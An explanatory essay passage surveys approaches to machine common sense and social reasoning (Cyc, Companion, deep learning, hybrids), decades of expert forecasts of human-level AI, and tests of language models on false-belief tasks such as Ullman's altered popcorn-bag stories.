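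Cyc combines kinds of reasoning, since its many methods work on the same problem and pass results to each other. But it is a poor example of cross-domain learning, because people had to find the shortcuts for each new area. The shortcut for chemical equations came from chemists and would not help with tenancy law. It is also hard to tell how well Cyc worked overall, because the fullest account comes from its creator. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint that the field needed a systematic description and evaluation of Cyc, to use what worked and learn from what didn't.

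Other reasoning programs did better by leaving the choice of facts to people. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, describes several in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* (2021). Some plan logistics under millions of constraints, and one finds bugs in Amazon's systems that appear only after a sequence of more than 30 events. No person could do either. But an engineer first has to decide what is relevant and describe the problem in formal terms. Handling Selman's millions of facts is much less of an achievement if a person has to pick them.

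### Several logics for one question

Logic engines also had trouble combining different kinds of knowledge. In an example from Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, anyone who stands to the right of Talia before 5pm makes her nervous, and Aly is standing next to her at 4pm. Most people can see at once that Talia may or may not be nervous, since Aly could be on either side of her.

Answering the question about the nervous woman takes reasoning about space, time, cause, quantity ("anyone") and possibility. Logicians have systems for most of these, but a logic of time can rest on quite different assumptions from a logic of space, and an engineer would have to combine several such systems.

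Khemlani and Johnson-Laird prefer to start from mental simulation. Their programs represent a statement as a small set of possible situations, such as one with Aly on the left and another with Aly on the right, and draw conclusions from them. A single situation can include a place, a time and a cause, so there is less to combine. The programs also make human-like mistakes when they consider only one possibility. But somebody still has to decide which possibilities to include, the same difficulty Cyc had with facts.

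### Companion and reasoning from cases

Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs developed Companion, a machine that reasons from remembered cases. It is a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind in which memory, reasoning and learning work together on many tasks. They based it on the hypotheses that analogy is central to human thought and that people mostly think about quantities in coarse, qualitative terms, such as whether water is getting hotter, rather than in numbers (*Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, 2017).

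Companion stores a case as a set of statements about how things are related. Suppose it has a worked solution for how high a ball goes when thrown straight up, and now has to work out how high a cork flies from a bottle. (The example is invented, but the steps are Companion's.) It first reduces each stored case to a list of numbers and compares these lists with the list for the cork problem. This quick, crude comparison narrows the stored cases to at most three.

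It then compares the full descriptions, matching the ball to the cork and the throw to the pop, and scores each case by how well the relations correspond. The equation from the ball's solution becomes a candidate for the cork. Qualitative reasoning helps Companion apply the equation. At the top of its flight the cork has stopped rising and hasn't begun to fall, so Companion can set its velocity there to zero. Companion uses ordinary deduction to check that nothing conflicts.

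Companion also generalises by merging a new case with stored ones that are similar enough and attaching a probability to each statement. After a few dozen flying objects, "it comes down again" would have a high probability and "it is made of cork" a low one.

Companion learned enough from simplified English and sketches to answer 11 of 14 questions from a New York State science examination. It solved some larger physics problems by combining the solutions of two simpler ones. It also transferred knowledge between physical domains and between games by building up a translation table from one to the other and then importing the rest of its knowledge. This was cross-domain learning, although two games have more in common than a kitchen and a removal van. The crude first stage may make transfer between distant domains harder, since a useful case that uses different relations might never reach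 the final three. The people in Gentner's review had similar trouble.

Forbus and Hinrichs acknowledge what Companion lacked. They cite a rough estimate that a machine would need at least 45 million examples to approximate a reasonable fraction of what a college graduate knows. A person would have to take in one about every ten seconds of waking life to reach that total by age 22. Companion also relied on simplified English, and on Cyc's hand-written entries for much of its general knowledge. Like most cognitive architectures, it ran only for the length of an experiment, so nobody found out whether it could keep learning for years.

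In *Software Social Organisms* (2016), Forbus argues that achieving human-level AI is equivalent to learning to build "sufficiently smart software social organisms". These would be systems that learn over long periods by working with people, first as apprentices and then as collaborators. He concludes that no single test can measure progress, and that researchers should judge machines by how far they can take part in human culture. By contrast, he later described the AI assistants of 2021 as pipelines that probably needed hundreds or thousands of engineers to keep them up to date.

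People do get much of what they know from other people, so an apprentice machine is a sensible design. But "equivalent" is a strong word, since there may be routes to the human level that don't involve an apprenticeship. In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), an interview by Manfred Eppe, the developmental AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer takes a more modest view. He thinks human intelligence is adapted to a social world that keeps changing, and that a machine would have to cope with this world to count as intelligent in it. But he points out that some animals do amazing things with hardly any social life.

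### Why modelling several minds costs so much

Bayesian inverse-planning models from the 2010s mostly dealt with one agent at a time. Baker and colleagues argued that even basic judgements about people moving around require such a model. If they are right, a machine in a room full of people has to run one for each person.

Suppose that five people are cooking together, and that each has one of 4 possible goals and one of 4 possible beliefs. Each person then has 4 × 4 = 16 possible states of mind, and the group has:

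16⁵ = 1,048,576

A program that does the full calculation has to work out how likely the cooks would be to act as they did under each of these combinations. If each combination takes a thousandth of a second, the program needs about 17 minutes to interpret somebody reaching for the salt, and nearly five hours if there is a sixth cook.

The numbers multiply because the cooks affect each other. If they were in five separate kitchens, the program could consider them one at a time, and 5 × 16 = 80 states would be enough. In a shared kitchen, a cook who picks up a pan may want to fry onions, or may be clearing the hob for another cook who he thinks wants to fry them.

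So far, none of the cooks has an opinion about what the others are thinking. Suppose each cook is sure, rightly or wrongly, which of the 16 states each of the other four is in. There are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible sets of such opinions, so each cook now has 16 × 65,536 = 1,048,576 possible states, and the group of five has 1,048,576⁵, or about 10³⁰. At the same speed, the program would need about three billion times the age of the universe. Real cooks also have opinions about each other's opinions, and aren't always sure of them.

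People cook together, so they can't be doing this calculation in full, and programs can also leave most of it out. *Too many cooks* (2020) describes agents that use inverse planning to infer one another's intentions, so that they can share a sub-task or split up and work in parallel. If an observer needs to know only which of three sub-tasks each of the five cooks is doing, there are a manageable 3⁵ = 243 combinations. But somebody first has to decide that the sub-tasks are what matters, rather than, for example, a recent argument between two of the cooks. *AutoToM* (2025) gives this decision to a program that uses a language model to propose a simple model of the agent, and adds more mental states or earlier events when the answer is too uncertain.

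### Deep learning before large language models

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It avoided much of the work of writing rules by hand, and in the 2010s it beat older methods at recognising faces, transcribing speech and translating text. But it used far more data than people do. Forbus calculates that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. For AlphaZero, a later version, the figure is about 4,800 years.

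All this training didn't make the networks robust. A few small stickers on a stop sign could make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. Some reading-comprehension systems picked the right answer almost as often without seeing the question, which suggests that they had learned which answers tend to go with which texts.

The best-known diagnosis from this period is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues. They argue that the networks recognised patterns, whereas people build models of the world and use them to explain what they see, imagine what could have happened and plan what to do.

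One of their examples is *Frostbite*, an old Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known game-playing network did badly at it despite about 924 hours of experience with each game, compared with about two hours for the professional players who set the human standard. More tellingly, a person who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score instead of the highest. The network would have to train again, because it had learned which moves lead to points and not how the game works. Since it couldn't transfer what it had learned to the same game with a different goal, it was unlikely to transfer it to a house move.

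Lake and colleagues propose several ingredients that such networks lacked:

- An early grasp of physics and psychology. Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other, and they expect people to have goals.
- Compositionality, which means building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who knows about wheels and boards can quickly make sense of a skateboard.
- Causal models, which represent how something came about as well as what it looks like.
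- Learning to learn, in which earlier tasks make later ones easier.
- Fast approximate inference, so that a system with rich models can still act in time.

They accept that a network might learn some of these ingredients, rather than have engineers program them all by hand, as long as it ends up with them. This makes the proposal more plausible but also harder to test, because one can always say that a network that succeeds has learned the ingredients. The list also doesn't explain how to fit the ingredients together. Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology could each work well and still give conflicting answers about why a man fell off a ladder.

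The tests may have been part of the problem. Deep reinforcement learning trains a network to act by trial and error, and Oudeyer complains that very few of its standard tests involved complex social interaction. Researchers had little reason to combine reasoning about physics with reasoning about psychology in a machine that only played Atari games.

### Hybrids of networks and symbols

Researchers responded by combining the two traditions in neural-symbolic hybrids. These pair a neural network, which is good at learning from messy data, with explicit reasoning over symbols, which is good at long chains of steps.

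AlphaGo was partly a hybrid of this sort, because it combined deep learning with a search routine that people had designed for such games. The network narrowed down the moves worth considering, and the search explored the positions that could follow. This is a good answer to the problem of relevance, but Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so it is not clear what the routine would search through in a social situation such as a dinner party.

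Another option is to put symbolic reasoning inside the learning method. Many machine-learning programs judge how similar two things are by comparing lists of numbers. Forbus and Hinrichs describe hybrids that instead compare relations, using Companion's matching method. One did as well as the best existing systems at judging which missing facts in a knowledge base were plausible, and it needed several orders of magnitude fewer examples. But what these hybrids learn becomes specific to the task unless the system stores the task's adjustments separately, so they can be bad at cross-domain learning even when they need very little data.

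Lenat and Marcus describe a medical project that combined statistical induction with causal reasoning in Cyc. A statistical analysis of patients' genomes found correlations between mutations and diseases, but many of them were noise. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation through a protein to bone loss. Such a chain usually led to further predictions, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records to help find out which explanations were right.

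Getting a network and a logic engine to share a language was much harder. Lenat's team gave GPT-3 a question about whether somebody had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and asked it to translate the question into Cyc's logic. The translation looked nearly right, but it identified the date as the thing that did the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc might be able to repair such translations, and proposed having each system check the other's work. Their paper reports no test of the combined system.

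### Which obstacles any system would face

Some of these problems came from the methods researchers used. Nobody has to write down that horses have heads if a machine can learn it from text. Only a machine with separate logics for time and space has to translate between them, and a single network may not need any such logics. The *Frostbite* network had to start from nothing because its developers trained it on one game at a time. A network that has already learned from millions of documents has knowledge it could transfer to a new task.

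Any machine with limited time has to judge what is relevant, because it must ignore nearly everything it could consider. A language model doesn't search a list of facts, but it still has to give some facts more weight than others. Text is a good guide to which ones matter, since people tend to mention those, but they leave out what they think is too obvious to say. As Lenat and Marcus point out, hardly anyone has ever written that people believe cats can breathe. A network has to infer such things from what people do write, and its mistakes may be hard to predict.

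Five people in a kitchen have 10³⁰ possible combinations of states of mind, whatever method a system uses to follow them. Any system has to leave out most of these combinations, and will sometimes leave out the right one. People do this too, so it isn't a reason to think that machines can't reach the human level. But a machine needs good shortcuts, and a machine that is excellent with two people may be poor with five.

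A different method also doesn't remove Forbus's problem of keeping a machine running and learning for years. A system that adds to what it knows can also add mistakes, and later conclusions may depend on them. A large language model starts with far more knowledge than Companion had, which helps at the start of an apprenticeship but not necessarily years into it.

### The 2019 roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) sets out what American AI researchers thought the field should do about these problems. It reports the results of three workshops, which Forbus says reflect the consensus of more than 90 researchers. Selman co-chaired the project and Forbus helped to chair the workshops, so the roadmap unsurprisingly shares many of their views.

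According to the roadmap, researchers knew how to build individual abilities such as planning and learning, but had no science of how to integrate them. They didn't know how a part that uses symbols should exchange knowledge with one that uses the numbers in a neural network, or what should decide which part acts next. They also didn't know whether a system should have separate parts at all. The roadmap lists "homogenous, non-modular systems" as one possibility among several, which left open that a single network could have all these abilities.

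It sets "stretch goals" for 2040. One is for systems that integrate various abilities to reason in complex environments, and a separate one is for systems that reason about social context. Each has intermediate milestones.

| Time from 2019 | Integrating abilities | Reasoning about social context |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Developers choose and configure off-the-shelf components | Systems consider social norms when pursuing goals |
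| 10 years | Systems combine a broad range of components and ways of learning | Systems reason well about conflicting norms and goals |
| 15 years | Systems handle the unexpected by analogy, causal reasoning and first principles | Systems negotiate or change their own tasks when other people's goals get in the way |
| By 2040 | Systems integrate low-level and high-level reasoning in complex environments | Systems behave appropriately at social events and are aware of people's emotions |

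The roadmap gives no probability for any of its goals, and it calls for substantial federal funding throughout its 20 years. Forbus warns that "a roadmap is not a schedule", because researchers did not fully understand the problems and progress would need ample resources. The 2040 date is therefore better evidence of the researchers' goals than of when they expected to reach them.

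## Forecasts of twenty to forty years and their origin, 1965 to 2022

Many forecasters before 2023 estimated when human-level AI would arrive, which the roadmap did not do. A common answer was 20 to 40 years, or 2038 to 2058 if counted from 2018. Many separate guesses and surveys fell roughly in this range, and the answers depended heavily on who responded and how they interpreted the question.

### Early forecasts, 1965 to 2006

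In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". The sentence comes from his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online record of AI forecasts. No machine had come close by 1985. According to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a page of course notes, Simon had also expected in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

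Most of Simon's colleagues were probably more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), 1% said 10 years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 (which would be 2022) and 25% said more than 50. Müller and Bostrom don't explain why these figures add up to only 62%, but answers of 50 years or more outnumbered the shorter ones by more than two to one.

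The audience at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, was even more pessimistic. Organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The question set a very high bar, since a machine that lacked any one aspect of human intelligence would not qualify.

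AI researchers as a group have not always thought success was 20 years off. The impression that they have comes partly from the kind of forecast people remember. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of predictions going back decades that the research group AI Impacts re-edited, reports that people who predicted AI in public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years may have more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 90.

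### Conference polls, 2009 to 2013

From 2009, several surveys put dates within the 20-to-40-year range. They began with the people most likely to be optimistic.

For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Six were PhD students, one was a software patent attorney, and all but four were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. Müller and Bostrom give median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2045 for a 50% chance of reaching the first three, which were 21, 31 and 36 years after the survey.

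The participants disagreed about the order in which abilities would arrive. Some thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine in conversation would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. On that view, understanding people would be one of the last abilities to arrive. But the participants strongly agreed that integrating a wide range of approaches was better than relying on one. Most also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would help much, and several thought it would slow progress, because they expected the breakthroughs to come from a few capable theorists.

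Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), avoiding the phrase "human-level", and defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. The table gives the median answers.

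| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

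The overall median of 2040, then about 27 years away, became one of the most familiar dates in the field. It relies on the enthusiasts, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts and that AGI researchers may be predisposed to expect AGI early. The criticism is fair, but the leading experts' median was 2050, only ten years later.

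Müller and Bostrom also left out respondents who ticked "never", who made up 4% on the 50% question and 16.5% on the 90% question. Among those who gave a year for a 50% chance, the mean was 2081, because some chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose a date in the past to balance them.

The survey also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could pick several. Cognitive science got 48%, integrated cognitive architectures such as Companion 42%, artificial neural networks 40% and large datasets 36%. These choices had no relevant correlation with the dates respondents gave, which makes it hard to believe that many of them had worked out the date from a plan for building HLMI.

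### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts tried to reach ordinary researchers in machine learning, not just those interested in human-level AI. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report the first survey, from May and June 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They emailed 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, to avoid attracting only people with strong views about it.

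They kept the name HLMI but made the definition harder to meet, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matches a typical bookkeeper, nurse and translator is well on its way to meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition, but to meet this one it must also outperform the best translator and cost less.

Each respondent gave three points. Some people named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, of a type called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, choosing the curve with the smallest total squared error. Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first person's curve gives to HLMI within t years, and so on for all n people, the group's forecast is:

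F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. Here is an invented example with three researchers.

| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Chloe | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Average | 20% | 37% | 52% |

The group's 50% date is a little under 50 years away, which Ana would consider far too late and Chloe far too early. The early part of the combined curve depends almost entirely on Ana, because the average reaches 10% as soon as she reaches 30%. So this survey's reported 10% chance of HLMI within nine years doesn't mean that the typical researcher saw a 10% chance. The method also can't represent someone who thinks HLMI will never happen, because a fitted gamma curve eventually climbs towards 100%.

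The average forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years, by 2061. Individual forecasts varied widely. As a group, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted who would give an early date.

A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away, 77 years later than the one for HLMI. Yet full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation that way too.

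AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, when 461 people answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 202 answered questions about full automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the results.

| Forecast | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 |
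| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38, which is within the 20-to-40-year range. The date for full automation moved 26 years later, widening the gap between the two dates to 104 years.

The reason people answered so differently is uncertain. Grace and colleagues point out that the second question emphasised the consequences for employment. Both definitions concern what machines could do, but someone who reads about jobs may think about unions, licences and customers who prefer a human barber, and so answer as if the question were about adoption. It may also be easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than doing a particular job one knows well. The 2016 answers about individual jobs offer some support for this. Respondents from Asia expected machines to automate the job of AI researcher in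 109 years, though as a group they expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, in 30.

Rewording a question can shift the answers even when the meaning stays the same. Asking for the year of a 50% chance and asking for the chance within 50 years both find points on the same curve, and someone who had firmly worked out a date would answer them consistently. In 2016, however, the two questions produced different forecasts. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the probability by given years gave later forecasts than those asked for the year at given probabilities. Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. That is a reasonable compromise, but it makes the 2061 date depend partly on a choice about wording.

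### Guesses from 2018 and Selman's dates

Three collections of forecasts from 2018 differ by decades. In one, the companies GoodAI and SingularityNET polled attendees at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Robitzski reports in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* that 37% expected human-level AI within 10 years, another 28% thought it would take 20, and 2% said never. The typical answer was therefore 2038 or sooner, but the poll attracted believers, and both companies were trying to build such a machine.

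Several attendees also offered dates for fun. GoodAI's chief executive, Marek Rosa, said ten years, reasoning that anything can happen in ten years. Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET chose 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said "between 20 and 2,000 years".

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at a human-level AI conference and two mainstream AI conferences, also in 2018, about the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% of them within 50 years (by 2068). Attendees of the human-level AI conference were again more optimistic than the others, and also more certain.

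For *Architects of Intelligence*, the futurist Martin Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs and asked each for the year by which human-level AI had at least a 50% chance of arriving. Five refused, and the other 18, most of them anonymously, gave dates from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093. Only two dates fell between 2038 and 2058. Ford noted that these forecasts were pessimistic compared with other surveys, most of which clustered between 2040 and 2050. Thirteen of the 18 dates were an exact multiple of ten years from 2018, which suggests that even these experts were picking a convenient round number of years.

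Selman's forecast was closer to the usual range. In his 2018 interview with Creighton, he said that in ten years, by 2028, machines would still be "very much lacking in understanding". In twenty or thirty years, between 2038 and 2048, they would probably have built up the knowledge of a young adult. He didn't say they would use this knowledge as well as a young adult does, and his own argument about combining kinds of reasoning implies that knowledge alone isn't enough.

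Three years later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he was asked directly about AGI and said it was "20, 25 years away", or between 2041 and 2046. The midpoint of his range had barely changed. He expected systems to master more and more specialised tasks, and generality to emerge almost inevitably as these abilities merged.

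Selman was much less sure of the timing than a reader would conclude from the numbers, because of an experience with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Ordinary planning programs could solve puzzles requiring about a hundred pushes. His team trained a neural network that solved puzzles requiring 1,500 to 2,000, but then found that it had not learned the general concept of a corner. A person learns within a minute or so that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, but the network avoided only the corners where it had already encountered this. Selman said it was very hard to predict whether researchers would solve such problems in two years or in another twenty.

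He gave no separate date for social understanding, but he argued that an intelligent system among others needs some idea of what they know and don't know, and of what they know about it, with no fixed limit to how many levels this reasoning can have. He thought any sufficiently complex intelligent system would have to develop this ability. If he is right, the machine he forecast would have to be able to keep track of other minds.

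### Brooks and the case for centuries

The latest of Ford's 18 dates, 2200, came from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor. He had already said in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) that human-level AI would take "well over 100 years", and perhaps many hundreds. He thought machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs might take 50 to 100 years.

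The forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. The magazine asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, and Brooks changed the question to when they would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". A machine could do every job in the economy and still not be conscious, so his forecast doesn't directly contradict an early date for HLMI.

His other reason, as Creighton reports it, is that true reasoning is several steps beyond systems that learn by recognising patterns. If several discoveries are missing, and nobody knows what they are, faster chips and more data won't bring the date much closer. But this doesn't justify a date as late as 2200. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the same magazine that current techniques weren't strong enough for language and common sense, yet he expected machines to reason about novel situations as fluently as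 people in 20 to 50 years, or between 2037 and 2067. Brooks and Marcus largely agreed about what was wrong with existing AI but disagreed about how quickly people would think of something better, and neither gave much evidence on that.

Brooks writes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the second most pessimistic person does. In Ford's book, however, someone else also guessed a distant date, 2188.

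### What the dates rested on, and how far to trust them

Some forecasters based their dates on calculations, usually about hardware. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told IEEE Spectrum that computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years, and that this trend had held for 75 years. In the same feature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain's cortex performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At Schmidhuber's rate, the hundredfold difference between those figures shifts the date of an affordable equivalent by only ten years. Calculations like this make a forecast of a few decades look quite robust.

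Forecasts based on hardware alone predict when the hardware will be available, not when the AI will be. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress by "grind", which takes hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Predicting insight is more like predicting when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, which mathematicians seldom try to do. Using a hardware forecast to date AI assumes that no insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't defend this assumption.

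They also had general reasons to expect bad forecasts. Experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next morning whether it rained. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 25 years waits 25 years for feedback and gets it only once.

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

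Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Another explanation is that forecasters choose about 20 years because it is near enough to make their work sound important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong mid-career. Predictions do cluster in that range, but about two-thirds of the supposed experts predicted a different timeframe, and Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence.

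Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, in which exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority". An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Brooks and several others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

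Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupations, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the results. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. So the clustering remained after the correction, but it was much stronger among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. The data were sparse, and the percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 34% because this band is wider.

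Forecasts of about 20 years came disproportionately from enthusiasts and people speaking in public, while surveys that reached more of the field tended to give about 40 years or more. The range of "20 to 40 years" therefore partly reflects a difference between groups, not only one group's uncertainty about a single event.

The AI Impacts date for HLMI barely moved from 2016 to 2022, and Selman's stayed roughly where it was too. If forecasters had simply kept saying that human-level AI was 20 years away, their dates would have become a year later every year. The objection that a new 20-year forecast is worthless because human-level AI has always been 20 years away therefore doesn't fit these forecasts. They could still be wrong, as Simon's confident forecast was.

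These forecasts will be hard to check even when their dates arrive. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Müller and Bostrom admit that they never specified whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, so in 2040 two people could look at the same machines and disagree about whether the median forecast had come true.

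## Language models on tests of belief and intention, 2023 to 2026

Since early 2023, when one language model solved nearly all of a set of false-belief tasks, researchers have argued about whether such models have theory of mind. Both the tests and the models have changed a lot since then, so a score means little without the model's name and date.

### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's bag of popcorn

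In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested several language models on 40 false-belief tasks. Half had the same plot as the Sally-Anne test. In the other half, somebody finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what they think is inside. He reports that a version of GPT-3 from May 2020 solved about 40% of the tasks, roughly as many as children of three and a half solve. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%, and GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 95%.

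OpenAI had not set out to build models that track beliefs. Kosinski suggested that this ability may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. If so, a single network can acquire it without a separate part for tracking beliefs.

Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist who had helped to write *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, was not convinced. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5. Lightly reworded, one of the altered stories goes like this:

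> A clear plastic bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The contents are visible, but the label reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag for the first time and reads the label.

GPT-3.5 then had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%, although Sam can see the popcorn. Other changes had much the same effect.

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
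|---|---|
| Original, where "chocolate" is right | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating, but an accidental extra space in the story switched its answer to chocolate.

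In another story, based on the Sally-Anne plot, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. A model that had learned only how such stories usually end would make this error.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails on 213 × 261, it scores above 99%, but it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a strong argument about GPT-3.5, but people would have trouble meeting the same standard. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did badly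 again, but the people also failed on half of the alterations.

### Misreading minds or misreading plastic

The transparent bag test requires knowledge of plastic as well as of minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time to find where models go wrong, and concluded that they often miss the common-sense step from seeing a transparent container to recognising what is in it. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, found that GPT-4 succeeded once they added a sentence saying that the character could see through the container. They therefore classify the original failure as one of perception rather than belief.

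This explanation defends the models' understanding of belief better than their ability to integrate different kinds of reasoning. A system that can reason about clear plastic and about false beliefs, but needs a hint to connect them, lacks an ability that people are supposed to have under the argument for combined reasoning. The explanation also doesn't cover every failure, since a friend's warning about the label has nothing to do with plastic.

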